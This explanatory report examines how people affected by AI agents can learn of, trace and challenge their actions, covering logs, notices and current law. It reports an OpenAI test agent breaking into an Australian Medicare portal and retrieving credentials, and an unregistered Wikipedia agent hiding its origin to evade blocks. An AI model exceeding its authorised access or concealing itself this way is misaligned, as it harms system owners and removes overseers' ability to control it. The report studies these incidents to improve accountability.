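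The hardest problem is agents whose operators never register them. The Wikipedian reports that on 19 March editors flagged a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its origin behind home internet connections. It never explained itself, and Wikipedia blocked it. TomWikiAssist had disclosed what it was and was blocked within days, so an operator who wants an agent to keep editing has a reason to hide it. Approved bots face fewer technical limits and may edit faster, which gives some operators a reason to register. But Wikipedia can't offer these benefits to agents that write articles, because the new guideline bans their work.

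Rules about speed and volume catch some unregistered agents, but an agent can edit as slowly as a person. So the system that carries out the action has to provide some of the protection, and apply it to every caller. An outside agent using Ines's password looks just like Ines to the airline. If the airline always asks Karim before cancelling his seat, he is protected whether or not anyone detects the agent.

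### When one mechanism is enough

A record and a log are enough, without advance notices, when actions are easy to see and reverse. ClueBot NG would be much less useful if it needed approval before each revert, and an editor whose change is wrongly reverted can restore it in a minute. That editor still needs a clear message afterwards with the relevant advice.

A notice is enough, without a public record, when an agent can affect only the person who runs it. Wikipedia similarly requires no approval for bots that edit only their operator's own user pages, as long as they cause no disruption. Someone whose agent sorts the files on their own laptop needs a warning before it deletes the only copy of something, but nobody else has a stake in what it does, so a public record isn't needed. Once the same agent can write to a shared calendar, its owner's colleagues need a rule they can look up.

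## How an affected person can challenge an action

A published rule protects a colleague or a fellow passenger only if someone is held accountable when an agent breaks it. Shi and DiFranzo take their idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as something an actor owes to a *forum*, a body that can question the actor, judge it and impose a consequence. A court can be a forum, and so can a complaints board with enough power.

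Alfrink and colleagues, whose 2022 framework was the only clear case of contestability in Shi and DiFranzo's audit, want designers to make a system open to challenge throughout its life instead of adding explanations afterwards. A practical reason to start early is that an operator can quickly add a complaint form later but can't recover evidence that nobody stored.

### From discovery to remedy

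In the earlier example, Tom lost his seat when his colleague Maria cancelled a shared booking through her agent. To get a remedy, he has to complete six steps, each of which depends on a disclosure.

| Step | Disclosure Tom needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn that an agent acted | A notice or receipt addressed to him | He blames Maria or an airline error, or finds out at the airport |
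| 2. Find the operator | The responsible organisation and a contact, in the notice and the transparency record | Maria, the airline and the agent's maker refer him to one another |
| 3. Identify the action | An action identifier that works without an account | Staff can't find the event, or they find a different one |
| 4. Obtain reasons and evidence | The rule in force that day and an extract from the action log | He can show that he lost his seat, but not that anyone broke a rule |
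| 5. Get a review | Who decides, by when, and what they can change | His complaint goes to a general inbox and he gets an apology |
| 6. Obtain a remedy | What the operator can restore, until when, and what it pays otherwise | The chance to restore his seat passes while he waits |

Finding the operator can be difficult because several organisations may have contributed to the mistake. For example, the operator may have given the agent too broad a login, and the airline may have carried out the cancellation without storing a reference number. Tom can't tell which of them was at fault, and he shouldn't have to. The organisation named in the notice should accept his complaint and settle with the others later.

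The reasons an affected person receives should come from the log, not from an explanation the agent writes afterwards. A useful answer could be short: "Our agent cancelled your seat at 21:14 on 20 May. Maria approved this, but her prompt left out your name, which clause 6.2 of our record requires it to show. We will pay for your replacement ticket."

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends short, plain-language letters when a decision has significant consequences. It cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow. An operator could abuse this by using a well-written letter to persuade an affected person to drop a claim they should win, so the person also needs a reviewer.

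Abiri wants reviewers to be impartial, have access to the evidence and meet published deadlines. The operator's own staff can probably act fastest, but they would be judging their employer, so it makes sense for Tom to complain to the operator first and go to an outside body if it refuses or misses the deadline. Abiri also wants remedies to correct both the outcome and the rule behind it, which here would mean paying Tom and adding passengers' names to the prompt. If Tom is still at the check-in desk, though, the airline should find him a seat before anyone argues about fault.

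### The Medicare breach

Even a large organisation can fail at the first step. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model without all the safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

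Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
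| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date the prime minister gave. OpenAI took about 55 of those days to document the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, but a first warning needs little more than the name of the system, the date and a contact.

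A first warning can also be wrong. OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open a system), but in its statement later that month it said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. If the agency had relied on the email alone, it would have had less reason to replace those credentials. A notice sent during an investigation should mark which findings are provisional, and the sender should issue any corrections under the same reference number.

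OpenAI has a policy for publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Delaying publication is sensible while a security hole remains open, because attackers could use it, but that is no reason to delay a private warning to the affected organisation. OpenAI concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

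The agency checked the inbox only once a day, and the responsible minister said the inbox also received hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but a passenger has nobody watching for changes to a booking.

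The Australian government had more power than most complainants to demand answers. The *Terms of Reference* that the prime minister's department (PM&C) issued for a rapid review covered AI companies' duty to notify and whether existing penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. This is planned but not yet required. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review asks officials to consider reporting requirements and sets no start date.

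Australia has obtained an explanation, an apology and some technical changes from OpenAI, including a block on live internet access in the research environments involved. But OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By Bovens's definition, the government could question and judge OpenAI but has not imposed a consequence.

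### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian passenger did obtain a remedy, for a much smaller loss. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death in November 2022 when he used a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its answer linked to a standing page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains. The chatbot only gave information, so it was not an AI agent, but agents can also cause the kind of conflict in this dispute, between a published rule and what a customer sees when making a decision.

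Moffatt applied on 17 November, within the 90 days the chatbot had given him, and the airline refused. Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* describes emails that continued into February. The airline eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the right page.

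Air Canada argued before the tribunal that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, a post to an academic mailing list on private law). It considered it obvious that the airline was responsible for the information on its website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

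The ruling suggests that a link will not excuse an operator's misleading notice. It also shows how much easier a challenge is for a customer than for a third party. Moffatt knew that he had used a chatbot and whose it was, and he had a screenshot of its answer. Without the screenshot, he would have depended on the airline to produce the conversation. Tom starts without any of this information or evidence. He would also need a different legal claim, because Moffatt won by showing that he had relied on a misleading statement, and nobody made any statement to Tom.

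Moffatt also had a suitable forum. Fodor's describes the tribunal as an online service that people can use without a lawyer or a court visit. The parties first try mediation, and a decision has the same effect as a court's. Still, 15 months passed between his application for the fare and the ruling. Air Canada had told him it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the damages corrected the outcome only for him, not for anyone else who had received the same advice.

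### Seven stages of one action

Shi and DiFranzo propose a test for finding such gaps before someone has to complain. Their test is to trace one action through seven stages and check what an outsider could find out about each. In one of their examples, a coding agent changes a repository, the shared store of a program's code. They assembled it from published descriptions of such agents, not from an actual incident.

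| Stage | Question | Answer for the repository change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | Someone asked for work on the code. The agent's login also lets it change security settings, and nobody said whether it may |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | Merging the change into the shared version |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect, and who can see it? | Developers can see every edit, command and test |
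| Checkpoint | Where could someone still stop it? | At the review before the merge, which is too late if a command has already exposed a password |
| Validation | Who checked the work, using what evidence, and could they stop it? | The agent ran the repository's own tests and interpreted the results |
| Recovery | What can be repaired, by whom and how soon? | Developers can restore the old code but can't recall copies of a published release |
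| Contestation | Who can object, who reviews the objection, and what can follow? | A colleague can comment on the change, but has no clear right to an answer or a remedy |

The agent here has logging, testing, human review and an undo function, but the seven questions show that these features don't connect. An operator that only checked whether they exist could overestimate how well the agent is controlled. The trace is nearly complete, yet a colleague whose file the agent changed can't find out whether the file was within the agent's task or who has to repair the damage. Shi and DiFranzo would add both to the action record, along with any effects outside the repository and the basis on which someone checked the work.

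The validation stage is easy to pass without an independent check. A human reviewer who reads the agent's summary may know only what the agent reported, and a second model given the same material may make the same mistake. Shi and DiFranzo therefore ask operators to state what evidence the checker used, how it differed from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails. In the repository, a reviewer could read the actual changes or run tests that the agent can't edit.

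Not every action needs all seven stages. A search, for example, doesn't have to be undone. An operator could also answer every question well and still have controls that fail in practice. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between controls that appear in the documentation, controls that researchers have seen working, and controls that have changed an outcome. Their test covers only the documentation, so it can show where a path breaks but can't prove that a complete path works.

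### Several views of one log entry

A complete log would help Tom prove his case, but it would also tell him about Maria's illness. Giving him only a summary would protect her, but might leave out what he needs. Shi and DiFranzo's solution is to derive a separate view for each reader from the same entry, under the same action identifier. For the cancelled booking, the views might look like this:

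| Content of the log entry | Maria (principal) | Auditor | Tom (affected party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action identifier, time and effect on Tom's seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule and record version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria's messages to the agent | Yes | Only the request to cancel | No |
| Prompt that Maria approved | Yes | Yes | Only whether it named him |
| Refund to Maria's card | Yes | Amount only | No |
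| Agent's permissions, model version and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Responsible organisation and complaints contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software should produce these views from the stored entry so that they can't contradict one another. Tom still can't check what the operator has left out of his extract. The operator could print a cryptographic fingerprint of the full entry on it, which would let a reviewer confirm later that nobody had altered the entry after Tom complained.

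The entry must also still exist when the affected person complains. Shi and DiFranzo want operators to keep evidence long enough for people to discover an effect and respond, and to set a different period for each class of action. The period should start when the person is likely to notice the effect. If an agent cancels a seat in May for a flight on 3 October and the operator deletes its logs after 90 days, the evidence will be gone before the passenger reaches the airport. If passengers have 60 days to complain after a flight, the operator should keep the entry until at least 2 December. Once someone complains, the operator should keep that entry until the dispute is over and delete the others on schedule. The Medicare case also supports a longer period, since a 30-day limit would have erased the records of the June breach before OpenAI's August review could find the breach.

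Longer and fuller logs have a serious drawback. Chappidi and colleagues, whose 2025 study Shi and DiFranzo cite, show that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, increase surveillance and provoke resistance. A manager could use an agent's log to see when an employee starts work, which tasks they hand to the agent and how quickly they click "approve". A log that protects Tom could then count against Maria in her next performance review. Employees who expect this may avoid the agent, or do sensitive work through a private account that leaves the company with no log.

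Shi and DiFranzo reply that accountability requires much less data than a system can record. The amount recorded should depend on what the forum needs to decide a dispute. An operator can store the request, the authority, the action and the result without recording every keystroke. It can also limit who may open the entries and forbid their use for other purposes.

This answers the argument for recording everything, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Some violations show up only across many steps that each look harmless, so an operator that records less will miss some of them. A ban on other uses also depends on the employer keeping to it, which employees can't easily check. Logging every viewing of an entry and letting a staff representative inspect that log would help.

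### Who has to do the complaining

Even with a good log, someone has to start a challenge. The people with the most to lose may have little time, may not speak the operator's language well, or may depend on the organisation they would be accusing. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the operator keeps the savings from reduced supervision.

To challenge the cancellation, Tom should have to show only that he lost his seat. The operator has the log, so it should have to show that the agent had valid authority to cancel the seat. If the operator can't produce the log entry, the reviewer should accept Tom's account unless other evidence contradicts it. Otherwise an operator would benefit from keeping poor records.

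Individual complaints would still miss most small losses. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 cancellations a year, 2% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs a passenger €40. Those mistakes would cost 400 passengers a total of €16,000. If only 20 of them complain, the operator can repay those 20 in full and still leave €15,200 in losses uncompensated. It may also treat the complaints as unrelated and fail to notice that a single software fault caused them all.

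An audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If an auditor checked 300 of those cancellations at random, about six would be wrong, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. But the auditor would need enough information to recognise a mistake. An entry that shows a valid approval and a completed cancellation looks correct unless it also shows that a second passenger lost a seat. For some entries, the auditor would have to contact the passengers.

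A consumer group or union can bring a collective complaint on behalf of many people, which spreads the cost of proving the fault, and can seek repayment for all of them. However, each passenger has only their own receipt, and only the operator can identify the others. The forum therefore needs the power to make the operator search its log for the same fault and contact everyone affected, including people who never learned that an agent was involved.

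Collective complaints suit people with similar losses. A passenger who missed a funeral because of the same fault has lost more than €40 and needs a reviewer to consider the case separately. An auditor who can only recommend changes may get the software repaired for next year's passengers while the 380 who never complained get nothing back.

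## What current law requires

Tom can insist on a notice or a log entry only if a law requires someone to produce it. The main relevant laws are the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems much like other products; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whose personal data an organisation uses; and a patchwork of American federal and state rules. The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally; the term "operator" in the Act covers both. The Act's strictest rules apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

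| What it produces | Duty | Who owes it | To whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | AI Act, Art. 11: technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | No: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Record | AI Act, Art. 13: instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | No: same dates |
| Record | AI Act, Art. 49: registration | Provider; public bodies that deploy the system | Mostly the public | On paper, but the high-risk category is not yet in force |
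| Record | California and New York: safety frameworks | Large frontier developers | The public | California yes; New York from January 2027 |
| Notice | AI Act, Art. 50: telling people they face an AI | Provider | People who interact with it | Yes |
| Notice | GDPR, Arts. 13–14: information about automated decisions | Organisation that controls the data | People whose data it uses | Yes |
| Notice | US credit law: reasons for a refusal | Lender | Applicant | Yes |
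| Notice | California privacy rules: notice before automated decisions | Business | Consumers, including workers | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| Log | AI Act, Arts. 19 and 26: logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Mainly authorities | No: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Log | US credit law: application records for 25 months | Lender | Regulators and courts | Yes |
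| Challenge | GDPR, Art. 22: human review of automated decisions | Organisation that controls the data | Person the decision concerns | Yes |
| Challenge | UK data protection law: human review | Organisation that controls the data | Person the decision concerns | Yes |
| Challenge | AI Act, Art. 85: complaint to a regulator | Regulator | Anyone | Yes |
| Challenge | AI Act, Art. 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer of a high-risk system | Person the decision concerns | On paper, as with registration |
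| Challenge | California privacy rules: opt-out or human appeal | Business | Consumers, including workers | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |

None of these duties requires a notice about one specific action just before it takes effect. The European payment rules, which tie a customer's code to one amount and one payee, come closest.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems in eight listed fields, including recruitment, education and credit, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices has until 2 August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. An agent already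 on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The AI Act's duties cover much of what a transparency record would contain, but the information goes mostly to authorities and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out these duties. The provider must write technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it available to authorities for ten years. It must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Affected parties have no right to see the documentation or the instructions.

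Registration comes closer to creating a public record. Providers must enter high-risk systems from most of the listed fields in an EU database, and public bodies must also register their use of them. Private deployers don't register, so the entry for a recruitment agent would describe the product but not the permissions that a particular employer gave it. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. A provider that considers its system harmless even though it is used in a listed field must still register it, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to summarise its reasons in the entry. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but the public will see only the provider's conclusion.

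High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Under the Act, the logs are for identifying risks and substantial changes and for monitoring the system in use. The Act doesn't list settling complaints as a purpose, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for that. In the earlier example of a seat cancelled in May for a flight in October, the operator could delete the entry in November, before the passenger's time to complain ran out.

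Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent with a good stop button and no approval prompts might therefore comply, even if it can delete a thousand files before anyone stops it. But oversight also has to be effective, so regulators have reason to ask whether overseers catch errors in practice.

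The registration requirement and the right to an explanation formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Registration is in a later section of that chapter, and the right to an explanation is in another chapter. Yet both depend on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections. They probably cannot be enforced before December 2027, but the text does not settle the question.

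Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends, not on whether it can spend money or delete records. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not a customer service agent that issues refunds, unless someone connects it to credit or insurance decisions. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this boundary in May. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the guidelines, though not strictly binding, to influence regulators.

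An agent can also become high-risk after its sale. If an employer turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original maker must normally help with documentation and known faults, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have to describe to regulators a system whose inner workings it has no right to see. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore advises providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. This inventory would also be a good first draft of a transparency record.

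### Telling people that they face an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems of any risk class. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

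The European Commission reads this duty broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that, under the Commission's May draft guidelines, an agent must identify itself as AI to third parties it encounters as well as to the person who gave it the task. The final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), followed on 20 July. It contains wording specifically about agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The Commission still describes its thinking on regulating agents more generally as "only preliminary".

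Even this broad reading requires the system to interact with a person. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists direct communication between them as one of the conditions. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, points out that an agent that communicates only with another machine falls outside the rule. If Maria's agent had emailed Tom, it would have had to identify itself as an AI. But it cancelled his seat through the airline's booking tool, so Article 50 required no notice.

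### Automated decisions and the people they miss

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An organisation that makes such decisions must also tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

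An agent that rejects loan applicants on its own clearly falls under this rule. If the lender adds an "Approve" button, the rule may stop applying, because the decision is no longer solely automated. European data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful, so the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. Many approvals would probably fail that test if anyone examined them, given that 86% of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. But the applicant can't see how carefully the lender's employee read the prompt. A nearly useless prompt could weaken the applicant's position, because the lender can point to a human decision.

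Tom has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act because travel booking is not one of the Act's high-risk fields. Article 22 of the GDPR might not help him either. Maria approved the cancellation, so the decision was arguably not solely automated, and even if it was, a regulator might not consider a lost seat significant enough. If Maria had used her own agent for a holiday, the GDPR would not have covered her purely personal use, and the AI Act would not have given her a deployer's duties.

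Under the GDPR, he can still ask the airline for a copy of the data it holds about him and any available information about its source. The airline normally has a month to answer, and may withhold details about Maria. An organisation that obtained his data from someone else must usually tell him so within a month, which may be after the flight has left. He can also complain to a regulator under Article 85 of the AI Act. The regulator takes complaints into account in its market surveillance but need not decide his case. For compensation, he would probably have to rely on ordinary contract or negligence law, as the passenger in the Air Canada case did.

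### The United States

American credit law connects an action, its reasons and a remedy better than most newer AI rules do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. For consumer applicants, it must keep the application and a copy of the notice for 25 months. An applicant can sue over a violation. If the refusal relied on a credit report, a second law lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

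The refusal triggers these duties, so a lender can't avoid them by having an agent make the decision. The notice may come weeks later, which is tolerable because an applicant can often correct a mistake and apply again. A notice that came weeks after an agent deleted a file would be useless. The law also protects only the applicant, who already knows which lender to ask.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must explain the technology before using it for a significant decision, let people opt out, and answer questions about how it reached a decision. It can often refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

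The pre-use notice describes a type of decision, so it is closer to a short transparency record than to a notice of one action. California's rules apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals can't sue under them. Colorado has chosen a similar model. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a law that gives consumers notice, correction and human review from January 2027, also without a private right to sue.

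The frontier-developer laws of California and New York focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing these risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting limit. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even the Medicare breach might not have counted as a critical incident. These laws can help outsiders judge the company that built a model, but they don't require a business that cancels flights using the model to tell passengers anything.

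### Britain and Singapore

Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health information. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Since June 2026, organisations must also provide a way to make data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days. A passenger without an account could complain this way, but only about the handling of personal data. The British transparency standard for public bodies is set by policy rather than statute.

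The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It was the first data protection regulator to address the subject, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, and its report is not formal guidance. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and can control which actions an agent may take and what information it can reach. It warns that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly, that agents will make more automated decisions, and that agents' growing complexity could make it harder for people to exercise their rights. It also expects it to be difficult to work out which company in an agent's supply chain is responsible for personal data. A&O Shearman found the half-page section on accountability short and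 was surprised by how little the ICO said about automated decisions, which the ICO planned to cover in a statutory code.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, comes closest to a point-of-action notice. It recommends human approval before actions such as permanent deletions and payments, and advises organisations to check whether that oversight works. It also recommends telling users what an agent can do and whom to contact about a problem. However, the framework is voluntary and gives outsiders no new right to enforce it.

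### Whether visibility comes first

Gaikwad and colleagues argue that usable rights are scarce because governments tend to make AI visible to themselves well before they let affected people challenge it. Their paper's title borrows two terms from the economist Amartya Sen. *Niti* means having the right rules and organisations on paper, while *nyaya* means how people actually fare under them. For any policy, they ask who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the outcome. A public inventory may answer only the first two questions.

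The researchers tested the idea in North Carolina. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the council released a roadmap in July 2026. Language models suggested codes for the documents, and two researchers who coded a random sample agreed with the models on 97% of decisions. The researchers themselves judged which provisions were binding as of 8 September.

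North Carolina required its agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and ordered them to set up oversight teams. The document that required agencies to notify people whom their AI might affect also stated that it created no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision. A person refused benefits could still use the ordinary appeal, through county and state hearings and then in court, but would have little reason to question an AI system without knowing about it.

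The interviews suggest this is because a governor can order agencies to list their own systems, while enforceable rights usually need a legislature and a complaints office needs staff. Gaikwad and colleagues also warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and published plans build public trust before people have any protection. They present this as a risk to test and do not claim that it has happened.

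The study has good evidence for only one state. It covers each of the other 18 through a single report, so it can't show the order in which they acted. The researchers interviewed insiders but no residents, and they spoke to different people before and after the roadmap. They also left some recent legislation out of the document set, including the state's 2026 budget act, which could have changed the result for some systems.

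Federal policy only partly supports the claim. The US government ordered agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020 and added notice, opt-out, human review and appeal in 2024. In April 2025 it removed notice and opt-out but kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals. The inventories came first and have lasted, but appeals have also survived, though without the notice that would have let people know they had a decision to appeal.

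Older laws contradict the claim in its general form. American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, long before any government kept an AI register. A 1995 EU directive already contained a version of Article 22. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that the pattern should be weaker where a legislature acts first, and name the EU and Colorado as examples. Their claim is more convincing as an account of new, AI-specific rules that executives write for their own agencies.

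The AI Act still leaves gaps in timing and enforcement. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI is in force, but the duties on logs and oversight, which someone challenging a decision would need for evidence, do not yet apply. The Act also sets a maximum fine for failing to disclose an AI, but its general list of fines omits refusals to explain a decision under Article 86. National governments can set their own penalties for such refusals, and the Commission can fine companies for them when it supervises the system directly.

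North Carolina's next deadlines will help test the claim. The roadmap schedules a public feedback mechanism for December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions for March 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues would consider it progress if the feedback mechanism includes a named office with the power to act and the disclosures include instructions for claimants on how to appeal. They also want public inventories to list each system's appeal route and a shared identifier that links complaints to the system. If officials instead cite the inventories as a reason to wait, that would be evidence of the risk they describe.
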